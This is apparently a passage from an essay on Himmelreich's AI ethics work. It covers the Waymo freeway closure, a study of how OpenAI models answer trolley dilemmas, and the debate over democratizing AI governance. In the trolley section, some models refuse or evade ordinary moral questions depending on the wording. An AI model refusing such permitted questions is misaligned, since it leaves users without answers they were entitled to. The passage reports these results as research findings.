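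But the closure only partly illustrates Himmelreich's point about mundane situations. He wants us to notice conflicts between values, and there was none in the cars' initial mistake. They drove into a closed work zone, which a competent driver can avoid and nobody would defend as a reasonable way to save time. The conflict arises afterward, when someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable while the company fixes the problem. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that cars would have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers for the service to expand, but someone else could reasonably accept any improvement over human drivers.

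In California, a public agency made that decision. Before the cars return to freeways, it wants proof that they can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that state rules also keep driverless cars out of certain emergency zones and require any already inside to leave. Outside California, Waymo stopped its freeway rides voluntarily.

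### Asking language models about trolleys

Researchers have also tested language models on trolley cases. In 2025 Jürgen Pfeffer, Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl reported that OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, was much more willing than the ordinary model GPT-4o to sacrifice one person to save five. They asked whether smarter models were becoming more utilitarian, or more inclined to do whatever produces the best total outcome.

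Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated their experiment with two ordinary models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3. He gave each model each dilemma 1,000 times in the original wording, which includes the name "Trolley Problem" and the question "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o answered Yes 30 percent of the time, GPT-4o-mini 99 percent, o3 87 percent and o3-mini 100 percent. The results don't divide between ordinary and reasoning models, because GPT-4o-mini answered Yes about as often as o3-mini.

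Nine days later he tried four wordings, 100 times each. One was the original, another replaced "Yes or No" with "No or Yes", a third described the situation instead of naming it, and the fourth asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of answers in favor of sacrificing the one person.

| Dilemma and model | Original | Swapped | Described | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
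| Lever: GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Lever: GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Lever: o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lever: o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge: GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge: GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge: o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| Footbridge: o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o favored pulling the lever in 14 percent of its answers to the original wording and in 99–100 percent when the wording changed. The first figure was low mainly because 69 percent of the original answers were refusals or took no clear position, not because the model was defending the one person on the side track. Himmelreich concludes that the question "Should I?", which asks for advice, triggered the model's safety training.

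His data suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The wording that described the situation also asked "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o answered Yes every time. When he asked "Should *you* pull the lever?", almost all the evasions disappeared, but 59 percent of the answers were No. So GPT-4o doesn't always favor pulling the lever when it gives a clear answer.

The footbridge results are mixed. The reasoning models endorsed pushing more often when the prompt described the situation, but o3-mini refused to answer the original wording 86 percent of the time, and o3 mostly answered No when asked whether pushing was permissible. GPT-4o-mini answered Yes to that question 92 percent of the time, much more often than when asked whether one should push. Those answers could be consistent, because an act can be permissible without being what you should do. But GPT-4o-mini's answers are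 hard to trust, because it still said Yes 91 percent of the time when Himmelreich reversed the meaning of Yes and No in the lever case.

GPT-4o's answers also changed when the wording stayed the same. The share of Yes answers to the original lever question fell from 30 to 14 percent in the nine days between the two experiments, with the same model version and settings. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or other software around the model. He can't check, because he didn't record the code that OpenAI returns to identify that software.

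All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models. The lesson about method should last longer. If a researcher asks one question in one wording on one day, the results may reflect the wording or the day. Himmelreich recommends using several wordings, repeating the questions over time, and counting refusals separately.

He also doubts that answering Yes to a trolley case shows a commitment to utilitarianism, in people or in models. He worries more that a model might by default recommend the same answer, whatever the details of the case, to many users who are inclined to defer to it. The challenge of scale therefore applies to advice as well as to driving.

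## Democracy and AI: his case against wider participation, and the replies

In November 2026, an existing California state agency barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Many writers on AI think ordinary people should also take a direct part in decisions about the technology. Himmelreich (2022) argues against this view in *Against “Democratizing AI”*.

Himmelreich wants to improve the democratic quality of the bodies that administer and carry out collective decisions, though the paper's title makes him sound like an opponent of democracy. He thinks wider participation is the wrong way to democratize AI. The paper came out in January 2022 and then in the 2023 volume of the journal *AI & Society*. It is consistent with his 2020 advice to corporations if a company can "democratize" a decision without inviting everybody to take part in it.

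### What "democratizing AI" can mean

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four things that people mean by the phrase:

- use: more people can use AI, for instance because it costs less,
- development: more people help to build it,
- profits: more people share in what it earns, and
- governance: more people influence decisions about who may use, develop and share AI, and how.

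Seger and colleagues think governance arguably takes priority, because wider use or shared profits are desirable only if the people concerned want them. A company can give everyone a free chatbot without giving anyone a say in how it is governed. Lin (2024), in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, warns of "democracy washing", in which the flattering label discourages people from looking closely at what a company is doing.

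Himmelreich argues against the demand that "more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI", from design to deployment. This demand concerns governance, although it extends into development. He isn't objecting to cheap access or shared profits. Lin points out that Himmelreich attacks only one way of democratizing governance, broad and direct participation. Other ways include ordinary legislation and small assemblies of randomly chosen citizens.

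The philosopher Annette Zimmermann is a leading advocate of the view Himmelreich opposes. In 2020 she and two co-authors called for oversight of AI by "all members of society". As Lin reports, one of their examples was a San Francisco ordinance that banned facial recognition in policing and called for "meaningful public input" before the city decides about surveillance technology. Himmelreich could use the same example, since an ordinary city legislature passed the ordinance.

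### Weak grounds

Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) detail his first objection in *Beyond Participatory AI*. Participation takes time and money and may lead to worse-informed decisions, so it needs a justification. AI could provide one if it coerced people, had pervasive effects on their lives, or involved them in a shared system of cooperation. They say Himmelreich denies that AI adds any of these. AI is coercive only where the institution using it was already coercive, as in a court. Its pervasive effects come from the underlying social structures, and it neither creates nor extends a system of cooperation.

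The Social Security Administration, for example, could refuse disability claims long before it had software to help. If its power over claimants isn't legitimate, the agency itself needs reform. Otherwise, it isn't obvious that new software needs its own citizens' assembly.

In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) read him as holding that any one of the three conditions would be enough to require democratic legitimation. If so, he has to rule out all three, because a critic needs to establish only one.

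Maas and Moreno Inglés first argue that AI is coercive. They grant that a single application may not be, but medicine, finance and the courts now rely so heavily on AI that people in digital societies can't opt out of it, and they count this as coercion in a broader sense. That stretches the word too far. You can't really opt out of electricity or the banking system either, and few people would call that coercion. Being unable to avoid something matters mainly because of how it affects you, which is a point about impact.

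On impact, they argue that we can't separate an AI system from the society around it. For instance, designers who decide what counts as a "fair" system affect how it treats particular groups. This is true, but Himmelreich can also appeal to it, because if the software and the institution are inseparable, that is a reason to govern the institution as a whole.

Wielinga and Buijsman have a better reply, a counterexample that meets Himmelreich's condition without redefining anything. Social media networks and search engines are possible only because of their algorithms, so no older institution had the same impact before the algorithms arrived. These platforms shape what millions of people read and how they relate to each other, and many people can hardly avoid them.

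ChatGPT, which appeared ten months after his paper, makes the premise harder to defend. A hospital's risk score is used inside a hospital, but a chatbot gives advice on medicine, law and work to people in many countries, and no single older institution is responsible for all of that advice. In his 2026 study of trolley cases, Himmelreich worried about many users deferring to one model's advice, which sounds like a pervasive impact. He could reply that users remain free to ignore the advice, or that the company is the institution whose power needs justifying. But the company's power is new, so on the second reply the argument that AI merely inherits an older institution's legitimacy no longer works.

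So his premise still seems plausible for a program inside a court or a benefits agency, but not for AI in general. Even if a chatbot company's power needs democratic legitimation, it doesn't follow that the legitimation has to come from broad participation, because a law might be enough.

Zimmermann (2026), in *How to Fight the Broligarchy by Democratizing AI*, bases the demand for democratization on what she calls a democratic legitimacy deficit. A small group of largely American companies and their owners holds the power over AI, while the risks fall on people everywhere. Her argument doesn't depend on whether any particular system coerces anyone, so Himmelreich's three conditions aren't a direct reply to it.

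### Relating to people as equals

Some of these arguments are about results and others are about how people should treat each other. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) makes this distinction for the choice between democratic and expert control. If experts would make inequality worse, that is an instrumental reason against letting them decide, whereas the reason is non-instrumental if their rule would amount to domination even when they decided well.

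Wielinga and Buijsman rely mainly on the non-instrumental kind. Following Young, they say that people are dominated when others can set the conditions of their lives and they have no comparable power. To relate to people as equals, developers must therefore give them a voice and take it seriously, even if this doesn't improve the system.

Wielinga and Buijsman also cite an experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods. People thought the algorithm was fairer when they could discuss and change the result, but not when they were told how it worked. Yet 80 percent of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman think this shows that people value being heard, but they admit that participants may instead have tried the alternatives and seen that the algorithm's division was already the best. In any case, the experiment measured what people consider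 fair, and a small group sharing out goods is very different from a country regulating AI.

The argument from equality doesn't depend on the experiment, however. Himmelreich can't defeat it by showing that experts would get better results. He can still say that equality is too weak a reason to justify the burden of participation, or that citizens already have a voice because they vote for the people who make the law.

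### Redundancy

Himmelreich's second objection is that wider participation would overlap with existing structures. Legislatures can already pass laws on AI, agencies can enforce them and courts can hear complaints.

Wielinga and Buijsman ask whether the European Union's AI Act is enough to protect EU citizens from domination, since they can vote for those who make such laws. They answer that it isn't, because any law leaves important choices open. If a law allowed only generative AI that watermarks its output, for example, that wouldn't mean voters had agreed to let companies replace translators with AI as long as the translations carried watermarks.

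This example proves less than Wielinga and Buijsman want, because democracies leave many such matters open on purpose. A food-safety law doesn't settle whether supermarkets may drive bakers out of business either. Wielinga and Buijsman would require further democratic decisions only where someone gains a dominating influence over other people's lives, but they don't settle how strong an influence must be to count as dominating.

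They also argue, more convincingly, that the legislature may have neglected the people whom a system affects. Lin cites research suggesting that US policy serves industry and people with the highest incomes but doesn't respond to the middle and working classes. A second body that does the same job as a regulator isn't redundant if industry has captured the regulator.

In *How to really democratize AI*, Zimmermann gives an example from Germany, where several states use police software from the American company Palantir under names that don't reveal its origin, such as HessenData in Hesse and VeRA in Bavaria. She thinks there has been too little informed debate about whether citizens want it. Public institutions bought the software, so the structures Himmelreich has in mind were in place, but on her account they didn't lead to a proper debate. He accepts that existing institutions have shortcomings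 and wants to address them. Improving them may well take fewer resources than building new ones, though some overlap is useful, as when auditors and courts both check the same agency.

### Cost

Participation takes time, money and connections, and the people whom AI treats worst often have little of these. Himmelreich thinks this "taints the democratic process" (quoted in Wielinga and Buijsman). Sandy, the single mother in Young's example, has a long commute and no secure home. If her city holds five evening meetings about software that allocates housing, she will probably miss them, while a retired engineer may attend all five. The engineer then gains influence over a system that helps decide where Sandy lives.

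Wielinga and Buijsman take this seriously and add a related problem. Organizers may keep asking members of marginalized groups to explain their experience, mostly for the organizers' benefit. The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus compares this to expecting people who use wheelchairs to become architects so that buildings will be accessible. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and asking them to decide about a system instead of helping to design it, since design takes more work. They concede that participation will be of limited use where many of the people concerned are unable to work, as with some unemployment benefits. Someone else then has to represent them, which is much closer to Himmelreich's position.

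Another reply is that harmful AI is also expensive. *The urban right to AI* (2026) points out that cities already pay for public consultation on physical infrastructure, and proposes more participation where the risks are higher. It would compare the cost of participation with the cost of harmful or illegitimate systems, including lost trust and later repairs. This is the right comparison, but it favors participation only if participation prevents the harm. Suppose consulting residents costs $200,000 and a bad system would cost the city $5 million. The consultation pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a bad system by more than four percentage points. Nobody can know in advance whether it will, but a city could reasonably pay to consult residents about a policing system and not about a program that schedules street cleaning.

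Maas and Moreno Inglés agree with Himmelreich that involving everybody is neither feasible nor desirable. They want representative groups to have real power, which they define using Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of participation." On the lower rungs, officials manipulate citizens or consult them for show, while on the upper rungs citizens share or control the decision. A developer who can ignore participants resembles a benevolent dictator, so Maas and Moreno Inglés would require by law that an independent person take part in the design process, suggest whom to include and check that developers consider what participants say. This takes far fewer resources than involving everyone, and it depends on the kind of institution that Himmelreich wants to improve.

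*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) raises the same concerns as Himmelreich about the resources participation requires and the burden on citizens, and also supports indirect democratic oversight. But it suggests that AI itself could reduce the resources needed by making it easier for people to deliberate and contest decisions.

### Moral blind spots

Himmelreich also calls wider participation "morally myopic" and thinks it leads to popular oversights and new moral problems. At a neighborhood meeting about security cameras, for example, residents may think mostly about burglary. The cameras will also record people from the next district who walk through on their way to work, but nobody invited them to the meeting. Even an open and unanimous meeting could therefore overlook the people with the most to lose.

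*The urban right to AI* acknowledges that organized interests can capture participation and that local deliberation can reproduce exclusion. To address the separate worry that citizens lack expertise, it proposes that residents decide on goals and acceptable risks while experts set the technical details. These tasks overlap. In a program that looks for benefit fraud, the threshold for flagging a claim is a technical setting, but it also determines how many honest people come under suspicion.

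Zimmermann admits that democracies often decide badly, but argues that corporate boards and tech elites are worse. This is a good answer to someone who wants to leave AI to companies. Himmelreich doesn't, so to answer him she would have to compare wide participation with a well-run public agency. Lin mentions a more relevant point, that a group of people who think differently may notice risks that a uniform group of experts would miss. This could correct some blind spots if the group includes the people who would notice them.

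### The wrong remedy for injustice

Many people want to democratize AI because of cases like the hospital algorithm that passed over sick Black patients. Himmelreich thinks democratization is the wrong kind of response to such injustices, in theory and in practice. According to Lin, he relies mainly on two conceptions of democracy, one as competition for votes and the other as a fair way of adding up people's preferences. Both give everyone formal equality and take no side on moral questions, so neither rules out an unjust result. If 85 percent of a hospital's patients benefited from a biased algorithm, they could vote to keep it.

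Lin replies that other forms of democracy may do better. In a deliberative mini-public, randomly selected people learn about an issue, discuss it with moderators' help and give their views or recommendations. In 2019 a British health research institute used two citizens' juries to consider how much accuracy to give up to make an AI system easier to explain. Some studies suggest that such bodies can reduce the effect of unequal power on a discussion and help people overcome their biases. But somebody still chooses the question, and a government or company may follow the advice only when it suits them, as Lin acknowledges.

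Himmelreich may not object to any of this. Maas and Moreno Inglés say that he himself endorses a deliberative approach to governing AI. His argument applies to majority voting by the general public, while a mini-public of 50 people is small and involves more than a simple vote.

Wielinga and Buijsman deny that democratization is mismatched to the problem of injustice. They think a process that effectively represents oppressed groups is likely to help. This claim is plausible but rather safe, because a process that gives due weight to what those groups say has already overcome much of the difficulty. They also accept that there may be better ways to prevent discrimination, and return to their argument that people deserve a voice anyway.

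Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, describe eight common arguments against democratizing AI as "traps" that seem plausible at first but rest on misconceptions. They also grant that democratization may have drawbacks. Even if they are right about all eight arguments, someone would still have to show that the benefits of more participation outweigh its drawbacks in a given case.

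The two sides are closer than they appear from their titles. According to the publisher's description of Zimmermann's *Democratizing AI* (2026), her proposals combine regulation from above with civic participation from below, and include stronger unions for tech workers and publicly owned open-source AI. She wants to empower "informed sub-constituencies", a more modest aim than involving all members of society in everything. She and Himmelreich still disagree, largely about how much participation to add to public institutions and how far to change who holds power inside companies.

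### Who is the public?

Anyone who wants the public to decide has to say who belongs to the public. Political philosophers call this the boundary problem. Himmelreich raises it for AI because software crosses borders so easily that the society living with it is global.

One answer is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whom a decision affects. Lin notes that for AI this could mean almost everybody, so she treats the principle as an ideal to work toward. A narrower answer, the all-subjected principle, includes only those whom an institution can force to comply. If an American company changes how its chatbot answers medical questions, a nurse in Kenya may have a say under the all-affected principle. The all-subjected principle gives no say to her or to an American user, because nobody has to use the chatbot.

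The choice between these principles should depend on why AI needs democratic legitimation. If the reason is coercion, the public is everyone who is coerced. For a benefits agency, that is roughly the population of one country, which already has a parliament. If the reason is pervasive impact, the public may be most of the world. This is a problem for advocates of participation, because participation is hardest to organize for the systems with the widest impact, which seem to need it most.

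But the boundary problem also affects Himmelreich's alternative. California's motor vehicle agency can answer to Californians for cars on Californian roads. An American agency that regulated a chatbot, however democratic it was, would answer to Americans and not to the nurse in Kenya.

### AI inside government

Himmelreich's proposal is easiest to apply to governments' own use of AI. Wielinga and Buijsman cite fraud-detection systems in the Netherlands and a program in Austria that profiles people looking for work. A study of Dutch municipalities found that civil servants often develop such systems at their own discretion, without a policy decision by the government. These systems are coercive because the agencies that use them are, so even on Himmelreich's criteria they need democratic legitimation, and the dispute here is about how to provide it.

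Suppose an agency receives a million claims a year, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. On a cautious setting, its software catches 5,000 of the fraudulent claims and also flags 10,000 honest people. A stricter setting catches 3,000 more fraudulent claims but flags 40,000 more honest people. Before the agency had software, hundreds of officials made this trade-off case by case, some more suspicious than others. Now one person, who may work for the software vendor, can make it for everybody by changing a number.

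This is a problem for the claim that AI adds nothing to an institution that was already coercive. The agency has no new power over claimants, but someone else, inside or outside it, now holds that power. Himmelreich described the same challenge of scale for self-driving cars. The change also supports his remedy, because a single number is easier to publish, justify and challenge than the habits of hundreds of officials. A more democratic agency could explain why it chose the setting, report how many honest people it flagged and let the legislature overrule it. Claimants could take part by appealing, or through a paid panel, without attending meetings about every program.

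Wielinga and Buijsman would accept part of this. They say if an elected government orders a system, citizens have indirectly helped to decide on it, so the system doesn't dominate them. But they add it can still oppress groups whose views nobody heard. Better administration could meet this objection only if officials had to find out what those groups think.

A government could also try to automate some of the democratic work. Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist, has proposed putting "society in the loop", partly by having algorithms combine people's preferences about how other algorithms should behave. This would be far cheaper than meetings, and Sandy could take part from home. Wielinga and Buijsman object that adding up preferences doesn't give anyone a hearing, and that the majority may still decide which procedure counts as fair. Himmelreich's 2020 objection to settling such questions by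 survey also applies.
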